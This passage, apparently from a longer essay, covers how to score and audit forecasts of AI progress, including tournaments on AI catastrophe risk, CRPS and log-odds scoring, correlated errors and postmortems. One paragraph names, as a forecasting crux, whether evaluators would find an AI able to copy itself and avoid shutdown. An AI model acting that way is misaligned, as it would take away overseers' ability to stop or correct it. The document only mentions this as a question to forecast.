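Finding good forecasters by their results takes time. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of people and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, then picking the top 2%. Full accuracy scoring is one attempt to shorten the wait. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock presented it in 2023 in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, which a journal published in 2025.

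Another approach compares each person's forecasts with those of their peers. This can be done immediately, and *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that it also avoids the role of chance in how events turn out. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) tested five such scores on 14 sets of forecasts whose outcomes were known. About 60% of the forecasters whom all five scores placed in the top 30% were also in the top 30% by Brier score, twice the share that a random choice would give.

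Under reciprocal scoring, people predict what another group will forecast and are paid for being close. It is meant for questions whose answers are decades away, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The hope is that if two groups are trying to predict each other and can't communicate, both will give their best estimate of the truth, because that is what each expects the other to do.

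The tests so far are encouraging. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups chosen for how well they matched or predicted other people's forecasts, and sometimes even single forecasters, were nearly as accurate as much larger crowds. A newsletter article, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, describes such methods as almost as effective as scoring people against real outcomes. But researchers can check this only on questions whose answers are known, and methods that work when crowds are usually right may fail when crowds are less reliable.

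Paying forecasters to match a group's median can reward them for hiding a more accurate view. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median gave a 9.3% chance to the score that AI later reached on the MATH benchmark. If the organisers had paid participants by closeness to that median, a hypothetical participant who knew it but privately thought the chance was 40% should have answered 9.3%. That answer would have scored 0.82 on the single-square Brier scale, where lower is better, and the honest answer 0.36. Paying participants to match the experts' forecast instead would have helped only a little, since it was also too low, at 21.4%.

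That tournament paid bonuses to people who predicted others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower chances of catastrophe. Better forecasters may see less danger, or people with common opinions may find it easier to guess what others think.

### Debating AI risk

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how a scored contest between rival camps puts pressure on the losers to admit their mistakes or play them down. A debate about 2100 can't be scored for a long time, so any pressure to admit a mistake has to come from the arguments alone.

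In the 2022 tournament, debate had very little effect, even among the most active participants, some of whom later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the original argument by the time they came. This participant also felt no connection with a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

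The Forecasting Research Institute's next project removed several of these obstacles. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The institute asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

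| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its forecasts. The worried group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end, so the two groups were still far apart. The debate accounts for only part of this change, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

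Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't cause their disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. The two groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

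The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views of 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a "no" would reassure the worried group. By the participants' own estimates, though, the answer would on average narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 points to 21.5. The two groups otherwise mostly had different cruxes. The worried group's best questions were about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Questions about economic growth and most measures of what AI can do, which take up much of the public argument, would not change either group's views much.

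Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. But if everyone waits for that sign, the group may respond late.

Even if the exercise persuades no one, it will let the institute check in 2030 whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would. To rank the questions, participants had to say how each answer would affect their forecast. In one illustration from the institute, a worried person at 25% would drop to 6.2% if a certain event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Forecasts of this kind are reputational bets like the ones Tetlock collected from political experts.

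### What should carry over to AI

The debates were about AI, but nearly all the other experiments used political and economic questions. In the Good Judgment Project's first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 14 months. Such questions are much more like forecasts of next year's benchmark scores than forecasts of when AI will match human abilities.

The core of the probability training should transfer to those shorter forecasts. The reader who compared MATH with the early history of another benchmark used a similar past case, as the lesson teaches, and would have been less surprised than the contestants. But the lesson doesn't cover which past cases to use. Cotra extended a trend, which the lesson also teaches, but went wrong by choosing the seven-year trend over the one-year trend. In the scenario lesson, people learned not to predict too much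 change. This is good advice for elections and treaties, where things mostly stay as they are, but it could easily make forecasts of AI too low.

Frequent updating should also transfer to AI forecasting, though the updates will sometimes need to be large. Anyone who raised their MATH forecast by only a couple of points on the day the Minerva paper came out would have underreacted. Teams should still gain from sharing information, as long as their members have different information. Cotra and Greenblatt both relied on the same METR graph, so a discussion between them might only have made each more confident in it.

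Forecasters can learn from accuracy scores only if they get enough of them. The accuracy group's lead developed over ten months, with about three results a month. Someone who answered only the AI Digest survey, which has seven questions a year, would need almost twenty years to see as many results as that season's 137 questions could provide.

Past accuracy in forecasting politics is the least safe thing to carry over to forecasting AI. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a newer, one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of questions, so general forecasting skill exists and can be measured quickly. But the superforecasters had plenty of this skill in 2022 and still did worse on AI than the experts. Anyone choosing people to forecast AI should give most weight to their record on earlier questions about AI.

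## Scoring rules and postmortems suited to AI forecasts

A forecaster's record on AI questions is easy to misread because many of the questions depend on the same few advances, and those that resolve first are mostly the ones where progress was fast. An audit that ignores this can make a good forecaster look biased, and anyone who trusts it may correct the wrong thing.

### Narrow and wide ranges

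In its 2023 review of its AI forecasts, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for questions about quantities. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of the probabilities that a forecast implies for every possible threshold. Gneiting and Raftery write it as an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is x or less, and H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual result and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, and if the forecast is a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the result.

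Suppose Ben and Carla both expect a benchmark score of about 50, with bell-shaped forecasts. Ben's 80% range runs from 44 to 56 and Carla's from 31 to 69. The result is 70. Ben was 98% sure that the score would be no higher than 60, so his penalty at that threshold is 0.96. Carla was 75% sure, so hers is 0.56. The table gives their total penalties over all thresholds, both for this result and for a less surprising one.

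| Result | Ben (narrow range) | Carla (wide range) | Someone who said only "50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 70 | 17.2 | 12.8 | 20 |

Ben does better when the result is close to 50 and worse when it is far from 50. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) states more generally that, among biased forecasts, an uncertain one can score better than a confident one.

The log score penalises Ben much more heavily than the CRPS does. Carla gave results near 70 about 400 times as much probability as he did, which puts her 8.7 bits ahead on the log score, but his CRPS is only a third worse than hers. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS stays finite even if a forecaster gave the actual result no chance. That helps when one odd resolution would otherwise dominate a forecaster's record. But overconfidence has been common in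 AI forecasts, and the CRPS penalises it only lightly, so organisers would do well to report both scores.

### What counts as an equal step

The CRPS depends on the unit of measurement, which matters for quantities that grow exponentially. Suppose the time horizon starts at 5 hours and doubles three times, to 40. One forecaster expected two doublings, or 20 hours, and another expected four, or 80 hours. Each was wrong by one doubling, but the first was off by 20 hours and the second by 40, so a score in hours favours the forecaster who expected slower growth.

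Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) make this argument about epidemics in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, and recommend also scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and results. When they did so for European forecasts of COVID-19, the ranking of the models changed, and models that had missed the start of an upswing fell further behind the others. An example in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that converting wind speed into wind power can reverse which of two forecasts has the better CRPS. Organisers should therefore choose the scale before the results arrive. The log score avoids the problem because the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same on any such scale.

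Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so forecasters can use log-odds for them instead of plain logarithms. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. A score of 20% has log-odds of ln(20/80), or −1.39.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

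Benjamin Todd mistakenly treated the first two changes as equal. The rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as the one from 10% to 20%. His replacement rule, doubling, works for low scores but fails at 60%, because a score can't exceed 100%. The log-odds scale works for both low and high scores, and on it the step from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 60% to about 75%.

Measuring in log-odds also changes how large some earlier errors look. The error in forecasts of the 2025 MATH score fell from 43 percentage points for those made in 2021 to seven for those made in 2022, or to about a sixth of its earlier size. In log-odds it fell from 2.8 to 0.9, or to about a third. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters expected about twice the actual log-odds gain on SWE-bench Verified and about half the actual gain on Cybench, so the two errors were again about the same relative size.

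Converting scores to log-odds assumes that the lowest possible score is 0% and the highest is 100%, but often neither is true. Guessing on a multiple-choice test typically earns more than 0%, and errors in an answer key lower the ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI rescales scores to allow for both when it combines benchmarks. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version. If the true ceiling was therefore 57%, a raw score of 40% was about 70% of the achievable maximum, and the step from 20% to 40% was a gain of 1.47 in log-odds instead of 0.98. With that ceiling, forecasts that scores on that version would pass 57% were wrong because of errors in the benchmark, not because the forecasters misjudged AI.

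*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that no scale has been shown to measure ability in equal steps. A score of 20% is twice a score of 10%, but it may not reflect twice the ability. The objection is sound, and log-odds don't answer it. They do keep forecasts from exceeding 100%, and past results can show whether trends are straighter on this scale than on another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together on one scale, so a forecast on that scale keeps its meaning when AI systems reach the top of a particular test.

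### Better than what?

A Brier score or a CRPS means little until the reader knows how hard the questions were. A skill score compares the forecaster with a simple rule. For scores where lower is better and a perfect forecast gets zero, it is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ rule's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who only matches the rule has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. According to *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the community scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, against 0.25 for an uninformed forecast, which is a skill of 0.17. On questions about quantities and dates, it scored 0.096 against 0.172, a skill of 0.44. Skill depends heavily on the rule used for comparison. If about 30% of the yes-or-no questions came out "yes", the community's skill against a constant forecast of 30% would have been only 0.01.

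Two especially useful baselines for scoring AI forecasts are no change and a continuation of the recent trend. In June 2022 the best score on the MATH benchmark was 50.3%, and continuing the recent trend would have given 85% a year later. Jacob Steinhardt forecast 73%, and the result was 69.6%. He missed by 3.4 points, compared with 19.3 for no change and 15.4 for the trend. His skill score, which is one minus his error divided by the baseline's error, was therefore 0.82 against no change and 0.78 against the trend.

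The two comparisons can also give conflicting results. Suppose a score is now 20%, extending the trend gives 50%, a forecaster predicts 40%, and the result is 55%. The forecaster's skill is 0.57 against no change and −2 against the trend. The forecaster was right to expect improvement but would have been much more accurate by extending the trend. Organisers need to define the trend in advance, since the trends that Ajeya Cotra could have extended for time horizons gave values from 16 to 54 hours.

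Skill scores shouldn't determine prizes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the organisers calculate skill separately for each question, and their benchmark rule gives an event a 10% chance. The rule's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing a forecaster's Brier score by the rule's makes an error count 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% therefore gets the best expected skill by announcing about 0.5%. This incentive to misreport weakens if the organisers average the Brier scores over many independent questions before dividing. They can avoid it altogether by basing prizes on the ordinary Brier score and publishing the skill score for readers.

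Averaging scores across different kinds of question can also mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* imagines a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who gives every rare event a 5% chance but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which is better. Scoring the rare-event questions separately would make it easier to find people who foresee unlikely AI breakthroughs. Comparisons can also mislead when forecasters choose which questions to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* explains that ForecastBench stopped ranking by plain Brier scores for this reason and now adjusts for each question's difficulty.

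### Ten misses or one surprise

One new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science at the same time. A forecaster who didn't expect the method will then miss on all three, and the misses are not three separate pieces of evidence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. If n questions have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, the equivalent number is

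n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent questions. Adding more questions at that correlation barely helps, because a hundred would count as only 1.98 and no number would count as more than two.

If ten questions are independent, an unbiased forecaster has a one in 1,024 chance of forecasting too low on all of them, so a forecaster who does should look for a systematic fault. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance is one in 11, and all ten misses may come from a single mistake or piece of bad luck.

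Overestimates can share a cause too. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon looked at Metaculus's early record on 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. He calculated a 2.5% chance of so few if the questions were independent, but warned that they probably weren't. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the chance to roughly 18%, which would make the shortfall weak evidence of bias.

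Forecasting contests can also reward overconfidence when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of questions about American policy in 2025, many of which depended on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain had about an even chance of beating everyone who forecast honestly. Someone who is certain that AI progress will speed up, or that it will stall, can rank first in the same way. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new deadlines, so that one lucky guess can't decide every result.

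### Questions that settle early

Questions of the form "when will X happen?" settle as soon as X happens, so the first to settle are those where X came early. An audit of only the settled questions therefore makes forecasters' predicted dates look too late.

If 100 AI milestones each have a 10% chance of happening in any year, a perfect forecaster gives a median date between six and seven years away for each one. After three years, about 27 of the milestones have happened, all of them before the forecaster's median date. An auditor who looks only at those 27 will wrongly conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated AI progress, because the audit leaves out the 73 milestones that haven't happened.

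Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events with a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. At every check before the last deadline, the forecasts seemed too low. Of the 2,018 yes-or-no Metaculus questions Lehmann then examined, only 35 had resolved before a deadline that had not yet passed, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points.

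The effect can be much larger for AI. Dillon found that seven of 41 Metaculus questions about the dates of AI developments had resolved, six of them early. The community seems to have underestimated AI progress. He then checked how many of the 41 questions the community had expected to resolve by then.

| Community's chance that the question would have resolved | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
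| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

If anything, the community had expected too much, though the numbers are small and one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have resolved. The collection of old predictions about human-level AI has the opposite bias, because only the predictions with early dates could have failed by now.

Lehmann recommends leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, including those that have already settled. An auditor applying this rule in 2026 would have to ignore the panel forecasts for 2030 that AI has already exceeded, which seems a waste. It would be better to collect a probability for each year. An auditor could then compare, in any year, the number of milestones the forecasters had expected by that date with the number that had happened.

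### Testing the revisions

Scores measure forecasts against outcomes. Readers can also check a forecaster's revisions against one another, even before the outcome is known. A rational forecaster who expects to say 30% next month should say 30% now, so their probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turned this idea into a test. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who overreact to news change their probabilities too much for what they learn, and people who underreact change them too little.

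Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 10% chance, raises it to 20%, 35% and then 60%, and the milestone happens. Counting the final move to 100%, the changes are 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40. Their squares add up to 0.255, which is the forecast's total movement. The initial uncertainty was 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and none remains at the end, so the movement is 2.8 times the uncertainty removed.

This doesn't show that the forecaster did anything wrong, because the equality holds only on average. If the forecaster had stayed at 10% until the outcome, the movement would have been 0.81 if the event happened and 0.01 if it didn't. Weighted by their 10% and 90% chances, these average exactly 0.09. A rational forecaster could also follow the gradual path. If the alternative at each stage was a fall to zero, they would follow it to 100% one time in ten.

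The path's movement is above average, which in a large sample would point to overreaction, even though four rises in a row intuitively look like a slow reaction. If we look back only at events that happened, every path ends with a rise. Augenblick and Rabin would need movement above 1.64 to reject rationality at the usual 5% level from a single path starting at 10%. They advise using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. Questions starting at 10% have an average movement of 0.09, so reaching 3 would take about 33 of them, and more if the questions share causes.

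Their largest test on human forecasters used geopolitical data from the tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed. More than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 events, and on average their forecasts moved 20% too much. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. This excess movement seems to conflict with Philip Tetlock's finding that experts changed their minds too little after a failed forecast. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the two. In an experiment and in betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after minor model releases and too little after a result like Minerva's.

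The test can't yet show whether AI forecasters update rationally, because the best-known AI forecasts are dates rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values, however erratic, isn't evidence of irrational updating unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 and back to 2029, but an outsider can't tell from those changes whether he updates rationally. If every few months he and others published their probability of AGI by the same fixed date, using the same definition, researchers could eventually run the test.

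### A postmortem procedure

These calculations can show that something went wrong, but a forecaster still has to find the cause and fix it. The following procedure combines habits that several forecasters already have.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Publish the reasoning and method with the forecast | People misremember what they predicted and why |
| On a fixed date, review hits as well as misses | A correct forecast can rest on bad reasoning |
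| Sort each error by cause: data, trend, definition or luck | Each cause calls for a different change |
| Rerun the corrected method on older questions | A correction may fit only the latest error |
| Publish the next forecast on the same question | Readers can see whether anything changed |
| Have outsiders do the grading | People tend to grade their own forecasts generously |

The first and last steps have the most evidence behind them. The students Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied misremembered their own probabilities, as did the experts Philip Tetlock studied, and outside volunteers graded Ray Kurzweil's predictions far lower than he had. Written reasons also help to diagnose a miss. Epoch AI traced the low Cybench forecasts partly to people who hadn't extended the existing trend, and it could do so only because a few dozen participants had explained their forecasts.

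None of this proves that either step makes the next forecast better. In the closest experiment, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for following good procedures. A postmortem could easily become another procedure that people follow for its own sake, which is a reason to tie it to a scored forecast.

The case for reviewing hits as well as misses rests mostly on argument, with some support from Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs took far more credit for successes than blame for failures. A review limited to misses would overlook the FrontierMath forecast in the AI Digest survey, where the median was nearly perfect even though one group of forecasters was too low and another too high. Fixing the review date in advance matters because forecasters who write only after a surprising model release will mostly find underestimates.

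No experiment tests the sorting of errors by cause either, but past misses suggest that the distinction is useful.

| Cause | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The survey's starting figure for AI revenue was months old | The number, with the same method |
| Trend | Cotra extended seven years of data when progress had recently sped up | The method |
| Definition | A system met a technical target, but nobody submitted the result to a journal as the question required | How carefully the forecaster reads the rules |
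| Luck | Bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics chips | Nothing, unless such shocks keep happening |

The last two examples come from Dillon, who found several such misses and concluded that forecasters should have been less confident. Definitions and bad luck are also the easiest excuses, so they need evidence other than the miss itself. A forecaster who publishes 80% ranges should expect bad luck to put one outcome in five outside them. If half the outcomes fall outside, the ranges are too narrow, however the forecaster explains each miss.

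Forecasters can quickly test a corrected method on past data, and may find that it also misses. Cotra's new rule was to forecast the next year's progress from the last year's. On MATH, the log-odds pace between March 2021 and June 2022 would have predicted 89% by June 2023, which was much too high, since the result was 69.6%. The slower pace of the following year would have predicted 89% by January 2025, which was too low, since the result was 94.8%. Two tests on one benchmark can't refute the rule, but they suggest that anyone who adopts it should also widen their ranges.

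Rerunning old forecasts is difficult because the forecaster already knows the answers. Applying a fixed formula to the data of the time is fairly safe, but making a fresh judgement about an old question is not. The choice of questions can also give away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question, asked in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appeared in a 2025 test that used only settled questions, the answer had to be "no". The paper found this flaw in at least 3.8% of one set of questions used to test AI forecasters, and in at least 10% of another. As with early resolution, the remedy is to use only questions whose deadlines have passed.

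The case for publishing the next forecast also rests on argument. Without that forecast, readers can't tell whether the forecaster has learned from a miss or is only excusing it. The most informative version is Paul Christiano's, in which the forecaster says before the result how much each outcome would change their other forecasts. The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* goes part of the way by using the measured pace of progress to produce new forecast dates.

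In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small panel of experts what research on AI forecasting most needed. The experts put validating partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities. Six years later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still listed independent validation of influential models as missing. It proposed that validators be independent of the organisations whose futures the models forecast, and that they test the models' assumptions as severely as climate models are tested.

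### Objections to the procedure

The procedure takes time that people could spend forecasting. In the accountability experiment, about eleven people rated each explanation, and few AI forecasters could arrange that. Most of the benefit probably comes from quicker habits, such as writing two sentences of reasoning beside each number. A forecaster with many questions could review the largest surprises and a random sample of the rest, so that the review includes hits as well as misses.

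A more serious worry is that postmortems can lead forecasters to overcorrect for their most recent errors. Cotra would have made her error on software worse if she had lowered her forecasts to correct the previous year's overestimates. When ten misses carry only as much information as two, a forecaster may have enough evidence to adjust one assumption, but not to rebuild a model around each miss. Rerunning the method on older questions offers some protection, as does making only part of the adjustment that recent results suggest. Steinhardt did the latter when he assumed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their recent pace.

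Strict grading may also discourage people from publishing. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave readers enough detail to find their mistakes, and newspapers reported that they had postponed their prediction of doom. Someone who says only that powerful AI will arrive "in due course" never faces such a headline. Forecasters could reasonably decide that vagueness is safer, and readers would lose the forecasts that are easiest to check. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting people forecast under pseudonyms with a permanent record, and by grading vague forecasts as uninformative instead of leaving them out. Readers can help by not treating a published error as worse than an unpublished one.
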